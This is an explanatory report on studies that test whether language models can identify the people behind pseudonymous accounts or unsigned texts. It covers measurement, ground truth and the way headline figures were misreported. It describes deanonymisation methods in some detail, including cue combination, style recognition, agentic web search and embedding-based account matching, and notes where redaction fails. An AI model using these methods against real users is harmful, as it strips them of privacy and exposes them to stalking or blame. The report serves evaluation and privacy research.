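# Testing whether language models can deanonymise pseudonymous users

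## Pseudonymous accounts and how a language model can expose them

A pseudonymous account is one that someone runs under a lasting name other than their legal one. Most accounts on Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topic forums, are pseudonymous, as are many on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Pseudonymity differs from anonymity because a person's posts accumulate under one name. Other users can come to know "quietlathe", for example, through years of posts without knowing who that is. Deanonymisation means linking such an account, or an unsigned text, to the person behind it or to another of their accounts.

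Patient investigators could always identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. Most users were protected because this took hours of work, and few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "practical obscurity". A language model can read a long posting history in minutes, and in 2026 several research groups reported that models can now identify people from such material. How much a given result shows depends on what the researchers asked the model to do and how they knew the right answer.

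### Attributes, usernames and people

Reports on this subject tend to run together three tasks of very different difficulty.

The easiest task is guessing attributes such as city, age or job. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The writer did not mean to reveal the city, but knowing it still leaves about five million people. Combining attributes can narrow the search much further. Latanya Sweeney showed decades ago that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, but someone still has to combine the attributes and then find the name.

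In a different task, the model receives a comment with the username removed and has to name the account that posted it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on Reddit. A correct answer can do harm, for instance by linking a confession from a throwaway account to the writer's everyday account. But knowing that the account quietlathe posted a comment does not by itself reveal the person behind the account.

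Most readers understand deanonymisation as naming the person behind a username. Naming the writer of an unsigned text, such as a peer review, is a similar task, but it involves no account. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of task from attribute prediction because the model must gather clues, narrow down the candidates and support a claim about one specific individual.

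Guessing a user's attributes and identifying the user are different tasks that are easy to confuse. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) includes a summary of work by Lermen and colleagues, which describes models that "infer where you live, what you do, and your interests" and then search for you on the web. The first step is attribute guessing and the second is identification. A model that gets the city right for 86% of users might name 60% of them or almost none.

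### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly names the owner of quietlathe, an invented woodturner. It could have got there in at least four ways.

One way is recall from training, in which the model produces a fact or association stored in its weights. Suppose the owner of the account quietlathe signed a hobby forum post years ago with both her username and her real name, and the page ended up in the training data. The model can then give her name when asked about quietlathe, without using tools or any evidence from the posts in its prompt.

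Lookup needs a search tool. Here the owner's woodturning club lists its members online next to their usernames, and the model finds the list. The link was already public, and anyone with a search engine could have found it too.

In inference from cues, no page connects the account to the person, so the model has to combine details the user has revealed. For example, quietlathe has mentioned a commute through Melbourne, a job calibrating hearing aids and a second prize at a regional craft show. Many people fit each detail, but perhaps only one fits all three. The model may also search the web for the list of prizewinners. Its answer counts as a lookup only if the search found a published link between the account and the person.

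The last way a model can expose the account is by recognising its owner's writing style. She also writes a signed newsletter, in which she opens paragraphs with "Mind you" and spells out every measurement in words. Given a quietlathe post about a film, a subject that doesn't help identify her, the model names the newsletter's author. Scholars have attributed texts by style since the 1960s, using counts of small words and habits of syntax. They usually try to hold the topic constant, because two posts about lathes resemble each other whoever wrote them. Lermen and colleagues instead treat what people say as the main signal.

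In practice, models combine these routes. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews, each grounded in public facts about a real person, and asked models to name that person. Without web search, three open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) still named the right person in 15–28% of the interviews. Wen and Li reasonably attribute these answers to knowledge in the weights, but the models also had to connect cues in the interviews to that knowledge, because the interviews were new and no training text could have identified their subjects. Recognising a person's style without writing samples at hand similarly requires the model to have learned beforehand how that person writes.

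These routes expose different people. Lookup exposes only people whose account is already linked to their name on the web, and recall only those whose link was in the training data. Inference from cues can expose people who never linked the two, if they write about their lives. Style can expose people who have published a good deal under their own names, even if they are careful about personal details. A test that doesn't distinguish these routes may show that a model named 50 people correctly without showing who else is at risk.

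### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

In a test, the query is the account or text to identify, and a candidate is any possible match for it. The researchers may give the model a fixed list of candidates or treat everyone it could name as a candidate. A model abstains when it chooses to name nobody. Abstaining is correct when the true match is not among the candidates, and often sensible when the evidence is weak.

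In a test of 100 accounts, each with its true owner among the candidates, a model might name someone for 40 accounts and abstain on the other 60. If 30 of the 40 names are correct, precision, the share of names given that are correct, is 30/40, or 75%. Recall, the share of identifiable accounts that the model identifies correctly, is 30/100, or 30%.

Precision and recall measure different things. At 75% precision, one name in four belongs to a bystander, who may be blamed for posts that somebody else wrote. Recall matters more to someone who runs a pseudonymous account and wants to know how likely they are to be exposed. Researchers can usually raise precision, but lower recall, by acting only on the model's more confident answers. If the model in the example gave just 20 names and got 19 right, precision would rise to 95% and recall would fall to 19%. Lermen and colleagues therefore report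 recall at a stated precision, such as 90% or 99%. Recall alone is not very informative, because a model can guess at every query and its wrong guesses won't lower its recall.

Recall counts only queries whose answer is among the candidates. If only 60 of the 100 owners had been among them, the same 30 correct names would give a recall of 50%, with precision still at 75%. Studies also score models differently, so figures like the following do not belong in the same ranking. The models in Wen and Li's experiments could offer several names for one interview, so they compute precision over the names that the model marked as high or very high in confidence, and credit recall whenever the right name appears anywhere among those offered. Desai and colleagues told their models to give a best answer even when unsure, and their headline figures are plain accuracies.

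### From film ratings to full identification

The modern history of the problem starts in October 2006, when Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record.

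Their method scores every record by how well it fits what the outsider knows. A film adds to the score when the rating and date in the record are close to the known ones. Each film's weight is 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The method then subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result, which they call the eccentricity, is below 1.5, the method reports no match, which amounts to abstaining.

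In most of their experiments, Narayanan and Shmatikov simulated an outsider's knowledge by taking a record from the dataset and adding errors to it, so they knew which record was the correct match. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates up to three days off were enough for 68%. When they deleted the target's record and ran the method again, it correctly returned no match with high probability.

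The study's tests on records produced thousands of answers that could be checked, but its test on people was much smaller. Narayanan and Shmatikov collected the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website where people often post under their real names. They kept the number low out of regard for the site's terms of service. Two of these users strongly matched a Netflix record, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while the figure for nearly all the others was no more than 2. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote that they had no "oracle" to confirm that the records belonged to those users. They also warned that the result implied nothing about the percentage of IMDb users whom the method could identify.

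Ko and colleagues have since repeated the record-matching part with language models. They drew three random samples of 1,000 Netflix users and gave each model a few noisy ratings from one user in a sample. The models had no web access and received only general instructions instead of a purpose-built algorithm. Given ratings for two films, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight films, all of them scored at least 97%. The task was much easier than searching the full dataset, because every target had exactly one match in a pool of 1,000, but the comparison shows that expert engineering is no longer necessary.

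Most of what people leave online is prose, not structured data like ratings. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal details from prose. They tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, covering eight attributes that included location, occupation, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. After a commercial tool removed places, ages, organisations and other direct mentions, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

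Staab and colleagues produced the known answers for that study by reading the profiles for about 112 hours and recording the attributes they could infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases, but they did not ask the users. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, and a wrong answer counted as a success if the reader had made the same mistake. Staab and colleagues pointed out that someone could combine such attributes with other public records to find a user's name, but they did not try it.

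Several studies in 2026 tested whether language models could identify people from their writing or search histories. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to published work. Lermen and colleagues traced Hacker News accounts to their owners. Desai and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2, given one text and no web access, named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 peer reviews that had never been public. Ko and colleagues used search logs that the internet company AOL published in 2006. After screening out histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, they picked 40 that repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests. In ten cases, an agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) proposed a name that the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. They report this as a count rather than a success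 rate because nobody knows how many of the AOL users are identifiable at all.

### Why the right answers are hard to come by

The AOL case points to a field-wide difficulty in obtaining ground truth, the independently known correct identity that a tester needs to score a model. Pseudonymous accounts are meant to hide that identity from outsiders, so public data supplies it mainly for people who disclosed it themselves. Wen and Li, who stress that nobody can measure the reach of an attack without known identities, found their subjects on a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and invite questions. Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and they concede that such people may not have cared much about anonymity.

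Disclosure causes a second problem. Public information that the tester can find may also be in the training data or a search index. Suppose quietlathe once put her real name in her profile. A tester copies the name as ground truth, deletes it from the profile and asks a model who she is. The model may answer correctly by using the cues in her posts, but it may equally have memorised the old profile or found a copy with its search tool. Because she never tried very hard to hide, her posts may also contain more cues than those of someone who did.

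The peer reviews avoid much of this problem. Their texts and the names of their writers had stayed in a conference's files, which one of the researchers could access as a former programme co-chair, so there was no published link that a model could have memorised or looked up. Ko and colleagues note, however, that realistic anonymised material with known identities is scarce, and that releasing it so others can repeat the test puts the people it describes at risk.

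## Turning a striking demonstration into a claim that can be tested

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked who had written them. The model named her. Her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes the same result with four more texts: a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Gemini attributed the column and the progress report to other writers, but ChatGPT correctly identified her as the author of the film review and the application essay.

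Other writers soon tried it on themselves. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that the model "reliably" identified him too, although he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. The blogger jefftk had mixed results in *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, where models that had recognised him elsewhere failed on four drafts of college application essays from 2003, each between 332 and 602 words long. Gwern's (2023) *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists dozens of links about "truesight", an informal word for a model's ability to tell who wrote a text. Several lead to similar demonstrations.

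These demonstrations cost almost nothing to run, and because they use unpublished text, the model cannot have memorised it or found it on the web. They were also a good early warning, since Desai and colleagues found the same ability across thousands of writers later that year. But a demonstration on one person cannot show how often a model gets the name right, or for which writers.

### Why one hit proves little

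People mostly hear about the successes. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reproduces the post in which Piper announced her result. She wrote that she keeps a set of secret tests for AI models and reveals them only "when they fall", so the public learned of this one on the day a model passed it. She added that earlier models had generally guessed wrong.

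The same filter applies across writers. Suppose 200 people try the experiment and the model recognises ten of them. Those ten have a startling story to tell, but few of the other 190 will write about not being recognised. In Gwern's list, several entries from 2026 have titles about Opus 4.7 recognising a particular writer, and no title is about a failure. A list of examples doesn't need to include failures, but nobody can work out a success rate without them.

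Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same Reddit comments in five separate runs. It named the right account all five times for 25% of the comments and never for 63.2%. For the remaining 12% or so, it named the right account in some runs but not others. Someone who keeps asking until the model gets it right, and then reports that answer, would count all of those comments as successes.

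Besides having published a lot, Piper is an easy target because, as Mills objects in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, she is famous within a niche and typifies its style. Her name is therefore a natural guess for anything written in that style. Piper's own article contains some evidence for this. When she tested Claude on messages a friend had written in a private chat channel, it got the author wrong, and one of the people it named was Piper. A model that answered "Piper" to every essay from her circle would score five out of five on her drafts without being able to tell her from her friends. To rule this out, a tester has to include passages by similar writers and count how often the model names her as their author.

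A text's subject can narrow the list of likely authors before its style is considered. Piper concedes this about her column, which was recognisably the start of a piece of political commentary. Desai and colleagues measured the effect on 34 newly posted papers about language technology. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a paper's topic and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one of the two was a co-author in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model received the full text and was asked who wrote it. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the topic questions allowed two names and an abstract contains some of the authors' prose as well as their topic. But they do suggest that a knowledgeable guess about who works on what can produce a good share of the correct identifications on specialised writing.

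Finally, the software around a model may give it the answer. Chat apps can add saved preferences, past conversations or the user's name to what the model reads, without the user seeing it. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a coding tool quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. That answer would have counted as correct without being evidence that the model could identify a pseudonymous writer.

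Leaked details can also push a model towards wrong names. One reader who tried to repeat Piper's result at first got the names of other writers, most of whom were in the reader's saved list of favourites. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

To guard against this risk, Piper used a private mode with memory switched off, asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and sent the text through the API, which lets programs send text to a model directly. All three gave the same result. Stevens cleared his custom instructions and changed his account name before testing. The API check is the most convincing precaution because the tester controls everything in the request. A friend's account is a weaker safeguard because it may well contain mentions of the person under test.

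### Repairing the test

Most of these faults are easy to fix. Before running anything, the tester lists the writers, choosing them by a rule unrelated to whether a model is likely to know them. The rule could be to take everyone who reviewed for a certain conference, or 200 accounts drawn at random from a forum. The texts must be private or newer than the model. The tester sends each one to the model through the API, with the same instructions and a number of attempts fixed in advance, then reports every outcome, including wrong names, abstentions and refusals.

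An earlier version of the study by Desai and colleagues, which had a much smaller sample than the later one, shows how much the choice of writers matters. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes the earlier version's report that Fable 5.2 named the writer of 56% of private peer reviews. Those reviews came from only six people. Desai and colleagues explain in the later version that all six were volunteers, four had co-written the study, and the two most senior wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews in the set. A result like that depends heavily on how much a model happens to have learned about two people.

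The later version added the roughly 15,000 unpublished reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The percentage was almost the same, at 55.5%, but it now covers a whole conference instead of a research group and its friends.

The leaked email address also led Desai and colleagues to query the models by API, except in a few cases where they judged that knowing the account holder was unlikely to matter. The choice of software can also change how many texts a model answers, and they had to control for this. Fable 5.2 left 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments unanswered through one interface and 14 through another. A tester who excludes unanswered texts when computing accuracy, as Desai and colleagues do, can therefore score different sets of texts for what is nominally the same model.

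### What a full claim has to state

Even a well-run test can lead to a conclusion broader than its results support. Piper returned to the subject in November 2026 with an article called *Say goodbye to anonymous posting*. In the passages that Weinberg quotes, she writes of "a total erosion of the ability to write anonymously online", but adds that the process is incomplete and that not everyone should consider themselves exposed yet. She is firmer about peer review, arguing that a given paper has few possible reviewers and that "stylistic tics are sufficient" to tell them apart.

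Desai and colleagues' results support her conclusion about peer review better than they support her explanation. Among 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. Citations are part of a review's content rather than its style, and the study did not measure how well the model could identify reviewers from style alone.

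Readers can spot gaps like this more easily if a claim states seven things: the population (the people from whom the tester drew the sample), the input, the tools, the candidates, the output, the error rate and the comparator (whatever the model has to beat). Changing any of these can change the headline number, even with the same model and texts. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. It could not have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Scoring the output differently also changes the result. The 55.5% figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and it falls to 50.2% with exact matching.

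The table fills in the seven parts for a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is what a reader might take from a headline about Piper's result, and the strong claim comes from the ICML reviews.

| Part of the claim | Weak: AI can identify writers from 125 words | Strong: Fable 5.2 can name the writers of unsigned conference reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Population | One well-known journalist, testing herself | 3,342 people who reviewed for ICML 2020 |
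| Input | Five unpublished passages of her choice, one of them 125 words long | 15,136 reviews that were never public, one at a time |
| Tools | Chat app in private mode; also tried by API | None; no web access |
| Candidates | Anyone | Anyone; no list |
| Output | One name per passage | One name per review, even when unsure |
| Error rate | Unknown; no count of all attempts | 44.5% of answers failed to name the reviewer |
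| Comparator | Two other chatbots, which often named somebody else | Four other models, which scored between 5.4% and 48.8% |

The first column supports a narrower claim than the headline, roughly that Opus 4.7 named one prolific journalist, Piper, from each of five passages she reported. That claim is true and still surprising, but it does not extend to "writers" in general. Piper acknowledges this, since the model failed on passages by friends who publish little under their own names.

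The strong claim needs almost no change. Given one unpublished ICML 2020 review, with no tools and no list of names, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer in 55.5% of the cases where it answered. The claim covers researchers who publish in machine learning, not the average Reddit user. How much a writer's prominence matters is a separate question.

The error rate in that column overstates how often someone trying to expose a reviewer would be misled, because the model was told to give a name every time and that person could ignore low-confidence answers. On newly published texts, Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. A full claim should therefore include whether the model could abstain and, if so, how often it did.

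### Comparators and added risk

The last row of the table is the emptiest. Comparing models shows which is best at the task, but a reader worried about privacy needs to know the added risk, which is what someone can do with a model that they couldn't already do without one. If a colleague could name the reviewer after a minute's thought, the model has added little. A commenter on Weinberg's article says that in philosophy he can often tell who wrote a paper from its topic and style. His claim is also untested, but it describes the human baseline that a model has to beat in a small field.

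A search engine is the easiest baseline to set up. Of the 106 published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, 82 spelled out the reviewer's name in the citation. A simple program that proposed the cited papers' authors as candidates would identify some of those reviewers without a language model. Its score would show how much of the language model's 80% on such reviews still needs another explanation.

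This comparison matters more for agents that search the web. Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, after removing direct identifiers, and it named 226 of them. They acknowledge that the agent depends on opaque search systems, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. One way to separate them would be to have a person or a short script search for the main facts of each profile with the same engine, using a fixed number of queries, and score the results the same way.

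Lermen and colleagues most prominently compare their agents with human investigators, writing that the agents do in minutes "what could take hours for a dedicated human investigator". They did not give any investigator the profiles that the agent received or time anyone doing such work, and they cite no measurement of how long it takes. In a conference abstract of the same work, they apply the comparison to Anthropic's interviews with scientists, where their agent reproduced earlier identifications. Li had also made those identifications with language-model agents, so they do not show how long a human would take.

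The estimate is plausible, but it could easily be off by a factor of ten. The closest measurement comes from Staab and colleagues, whose labellers took about 13 minutes per Reddit profile, but they only recorded attributes and didn't look for names. A proper trial would give trained investigators the same profiles and web access, and record how many people they had named correctly and wrongly after 15 minutes, an hour and four hours.

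Lermen and colleagues' broader argument can hold even if a human investigator wouldn't need hours to identify someone. They measured the agent's cost at $1–4 a profile, which would pay for two to eight minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. Even if investigators needed only 20 minutes, the agent would be cheaper, and unlike them it can work through thousands of accounts at once. Without a trial, though, Lermen and colleagues cannot say whether the agent finds people an investigator would miss, or the reverse.

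Lermen and colleagues did test the third kind of rival, an algorithm without AI. They adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's 2008 method, which had matched Netflix records, to find the Hacker News account belonging to a given LinkedIn profile among some 89,000 accounts. At 90% precision, the adapted method had a recall of 0.1%, or one person out of 987, compared with 54.2% for the full system of language models.

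Whether that contest was fair depends partly on what information the older method used. It described each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers, schools and job roles. To compare two people, it divided the total weight of the attributes they shared by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of them had. Rare attributes carried more weight, as in the Netflix version.

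The older method had some help, because a language model extracted the attributes from the Hacker News posts. But it was also at a disadvantage, because its fixed list of 332 attributes left out the unusual hobbies and obscure projects that might identify a user, while the language models read a summary of everything the user had revealed.

The division also makes talkative users harder to match. Suppose a LinkedIn profile has ten attributes of equal weight, and its owner's Hacker News account reveals three of them and five others that it omits. The owner's account scores 3/15, or 0.2. A stranger's account that reveals only three attributes, all of them on the profile, scores 3/10, or 0.3, and is ranked as the better match. The score that Narayanan and Shmatikov used for Netflix did not divide by the attributes of both sides, and neither did the version that Lermen and colleagues used in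 one of their Reddit tests.

So 0.1% is a fair measure of this particular adaptation but a poor guide to what software without language models can do. Lermen and colleagues' baselines are all variants of the same algorithm, although their abstract calls the comparison "the best non-LLM method". They did not try an ordinary full-text keyword search weighted towards rare words or a conventional writing-style classifier, either of which would have been a stronger baseline.

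The first stage of the paper's system turns each profile summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and picks the nearest match. That stage alone reached 26.3% recall at 90% precision, about half of the full system's 54.2%. At that point no model had compared any two profiles, although models had written the summaries.

A test on Reddit's film forums gave the language models and the 2008 method the same film titles, estimated ratings and dates, which are much closer to the data the 2008 method was built for. At 99% precision, the language models had a recall of 2.8% and the 2008 method 0%. Ko and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm is quite useful on real Netflix records. Language models clearly do better than the older approach on prose, but no experiment has yet measured by how much they beat the best conventional software.

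### Where the 68% figure comes from

The most widely repeated figure from this work is "68% recall at 90% precision". In their abstract, Lermen and colleagues contrast it with a result near 0% for the non-AI method. They do not say there which experiment produced it, and three of their results come close to it.

| Experiment by Lermen and colleagues | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Non-AI method |
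|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searching the web for Hacker News users | Open web | 67% | Not tested |
| LinkedIn profiles matched with Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 54–55% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a reduced pool | 1,000 | 68.3% | Not reported |
| Reddit histories split by date into two artificial accounts | 10,000 | 67.3% | 0.4% |

The 68% figure most likely comes from the experiment on split Reddit histories. The abstract contrasts recall in the high sixties with near-zero recall for a classical method, and that experiment has both results, which the paper charts side by side. However, its recall was 67.3%, which rounds to 67%. The only result that rounds to 68% comes from the LinkedIn matching after Lermen and colleagues had cut the pool to 1,000 candidates, and they report no classical score for that pool. Either way, 68% is not the success rate for matching LinkedIn profiles with Hacker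 News accounts in the full pool, which was 54% in the main experiment and 55% in a separate analysis of pool size.

News reports nevertheless attached the 68% figure to the task of linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. beSpacific's *LLMs can unmask pseudonymous users at scale with surprising accuracy* carries an Ars Technica extract that describes experiments linking people to accounts on more than one platform, then gives recall "as high as 68 percent". Particle.news' *Study Finds AI Can Unmask Pseudonymous Accounts at Scale* is more explicit and reports up to 68% correct matches, "including links between Hacker News accounts and known LinkedIn profiles". The mistake is easy to make because the abstract lists three datasets, beginning with Hacker News and LinkedIn, and then gives one best figure for all of them. If the figure comes from the split histories, it measures how often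 a model could match two halves of the same Reddit account, a task that involved no real names.

Other reports mixed up different parts of the claim. CyberInsider's *LLMs can break online pseudonymity and identify users across platforms* gives the agent's 67% correctly but compares it with near-zero recall for classical methods, which Lermen and colleagues did not run on that test. It also reports 45% recall at 99% precision for the split Reddit accounts, but that result came from the LinkedIn matching. At the same precision, recall on Reddit was 38.4% for histories split by date and 2.8% for the film forums.

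Futurism's *Your Identity Are Belong to Us* says the agent "unmasked an astonishing two-thirds of users" of Hacker News and Reddit, a claim that leaves out which users were tested. Two-thirds is correct for the 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues also tested the same kind of agent on two small Reddit groups, where it named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice.

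## Testing on users who linked their own accounts

Lermen and colleagues took their ground truth from Hacker News users whose public bios link to LinkedIn, where members list their jobs under their real names. They hid each link and other details that directly identified the user, then tested whether language models could recover the link.

They ran the test in both directions. Their web-searching agent started from a Hacker News account, as someone trying to unmask a commenter might. Their matching system, which combines several models, started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000. A stalker who knew someone's name and wanted to find their pseudonymous posts would also start from the person's identity.

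### Hiding the link

A language model did the redaction, following rules based on what a web search for each detail would find. It deleted anything that would lead directly to the account's owner, such as personal website and blog addresses, social media handles, and the names of the owner's repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It replaced the names of unusual projects with general descriptions, so the founder of a named programming community became "the founder of a programming community".

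The model kept details that seemed too broad to identify the owner, including employers, universities, places, age, sex, hobbies and technical skills. It also kept the names of colleagues and local businesses, because searching for one of those names finds that person or business, not the owner. If quietlathe had been in the test, the model would have deleted her newsletter's address but kept Melbourne, her job calibrating hearing aids and the name of the workmate who borrows her chisels.

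A model condensed each user's comments and submissions into a profile of stated and inferred facts about their career, interests and circumstances. The agent received a redacted description based on that profile and did not see the username or the original posts. The matching system also used summaries like this.

### Searching the web for the owner

Of the 338 Hacker News users, the agent identified 226 correctly, named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on 86. The published breakdown leaves out one account. The people in the two small Reddit groups had also revealed who they were. The academics' usernames revealed their real names, and the career posters had shared their LinkedIn addresses in a software careers forum to get comments on their CVs.

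| Group | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% (62–72%) | 90% (86–93%) |
| 25 Reddit academics | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% (33–70%) | 72% (49–88%) |
| 36 Reddit career posters | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% (14–41%) | 90% (60–98%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts with Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples. Of the two 90% precision figures, the one for the career posters is less certain because it rests on only ten names, and a true precision of 60% would be compatible with it. There are also too few names to tell whether the agent was really less precise on the academics.

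The differences in recall are easier to interpret. The intervals for the Hacker News users and the career posters are far apart, although everyone in both groups had published a link to their LinkedIn profile. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posters mostly discussed generic software topics, which left little to distinguish them once the direct identifiers were removed.

The career posters may also represent ordinary pseudonymous users better than the Hacker News users do, because they had revealed their names once, for a specific purpose, while the Hacker News users kept a link in their bios. Thirty-six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that recall can fall sharply when users write less about themselves.

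### Finding the account of a known person

The matching experiment used 987 LinkedIn profiles, whose owners had 995 Hacker News accounts between them. Every profile had at least one true match in the pool, so the match prior π was 100%. For each profile, the system picked the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries. A fast, cheap model then chose the most likely match or abstained, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, judged whether the chosen account belonged to the same person and gave a confidence score. Lermen and colleagues counted only matches above a threshold score, which they set to reach the precision they wanted.

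For the pool of 89,000, the paper reports 54% recall at 90% precision but gives two different figures for recall at 99% precision. Its main results table gives 45.1%, but its discussion of how the system performs on larger pools gives 33.0%.

Lermen and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it could arise because 99% precision allows so few mistakes. At 45.1% recall, the system makes about 445 correct matches and can make only four mistakes. A fifth would lower precision to 98.9%, and the researchers would have to raise the required score and lose many correct matches. If the figures come from separate runs, one or two wrong matches with high scores could account for most of the difference. At 90% precision, where the system can make about 60 mistakes, the same two analyses agree to within one percentage point.

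The paper's confidence interval for the higher figure, 42.1–48.2%, does not account for this kind of instability because it assumes a fixed required score. The researchers could choose that score only because they knew the right answers. A safer claim is that the system found between a third and 45% of the accounts at 99% precision.

When the system chose the account with the most similar summary, without a model comparing the candidates, its recall at that precision was 4.4%, far below even the lower figure.

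### Why linked users may be easier to find

Lermen and colleagues write that the edited profiles in the agent test are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". This could have several causes, and a tester would have to check each differently.

People who link an account to their CV may also write more freely about their employer, city and projects, which would push recall above the level for users who reveal less. Goga, Loiseau and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks*, measured a similar effect with older software that matched Twitter and Facebook profiles by name, username, location, photo and friends. They compared users who had listed their other profiles on Google+, Google's former social network, with users they found by entering email addresses from a spammer's mailing list into social networks' friend-finding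 tools. Users in the second group didn't need to have linked any accounts to be included, and their Twitter accounts resembled randomly chosen ones in age, followers and number of tweets.

At 95% precision, the software had a recall of 50% for people who had linked their own profiles and 19% for the email group. The self-linked users had also filled in more of their profiles. For example, 96% had a Twitter photo, compared with 69% of the email group. Goga and colleagues called earlier results based on self-linked users "overly optimistic".

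If the same ratio held on Hacker News, the matching system's recall would fall from 54% to about 21%. The ratio could easily differ there, because Goga and colleagues compared profile fields instead of prose, and most of the people they studied used similar names on both sites. But their result is good evidence for the direction of the bias, and it shows that the effect can be large.

A tester can look for this bias without identifying anyone. Lermen and colleagues could count how many of the attributes from their non-AI baseline appear in the linked accounts, and compare that with the count for a random sample of the other 88,000. If linked users reveal more, the tester can report recall separately for people who reveal a little and people who reveal a lot. The researchers did this in a test on Reddit film forums, where recall rose steeply with the number of films a user had discussed.

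Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in their bio may well give their job title and employer there too. The redaction removes the address but keeps the employer, which also appears on the LinkedIn profile. The matching system may therefore have found some people by comparing their bio with their LinkedIn profile, without needing their comments. Lermen and colleagues report no run without the bios, although it would be a simple experiment. If recall held up without them, the result would be much stronger evidence about users who leave their bio empty.

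#### Details that survive redaction

A redacting model can also miss direct identifiers. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of anonymisation tools on synthetic texts and found that even the best were far from perfect, particularly when direct identifiers were not written in standard ways. A model that easily recognises a web address might miss a username spelled out in words. Any identifiers left in the text would raise recall, because the agent could search for them directly.

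Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone in combination. The redaction rules keep an employer's name because searching for it finds thousands of people, and a colleague's name because searching for it finds someone else. Together, the two might lead to a web page that lists a team of six. Wen and Li tested a common kind of redaction by using software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 of their synthetic interviews that at least one model had already traced to the right person. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. The average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, because ordinary phrases about a person's role, project and dates contained much of the identifying information.

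Combinations like these don't necessarily make a test flawed, because genuinely pseudonymous users also mention their jobs and cities, and the researchers want to measure inference from such cues. The combinations inflate recall only if linked users leave more of them than other people do.

To separate these possibilities, a tester can have people read a random sample of the redacted descriptions and count the direct identifiers that remain. Rerunning the test with the names of employers and colleagues removed would show how much the result depends on them. The tester should also redact every account in the pool the same way, since otherwise the models might recognise the right accounts by the traces of editing. Lermen and colleagues describe the Hacker News side as anonymised, which suggests that they redacted all the accounts there, but they do not report how often the redaction failed.

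#### A link that is still public

The real bios, with their links, stayed online during the agent experiment, so the agent may have found some of its answers by looking up those bios. This can only have raised its recall. It does not affect the matching system, which did not search the web.

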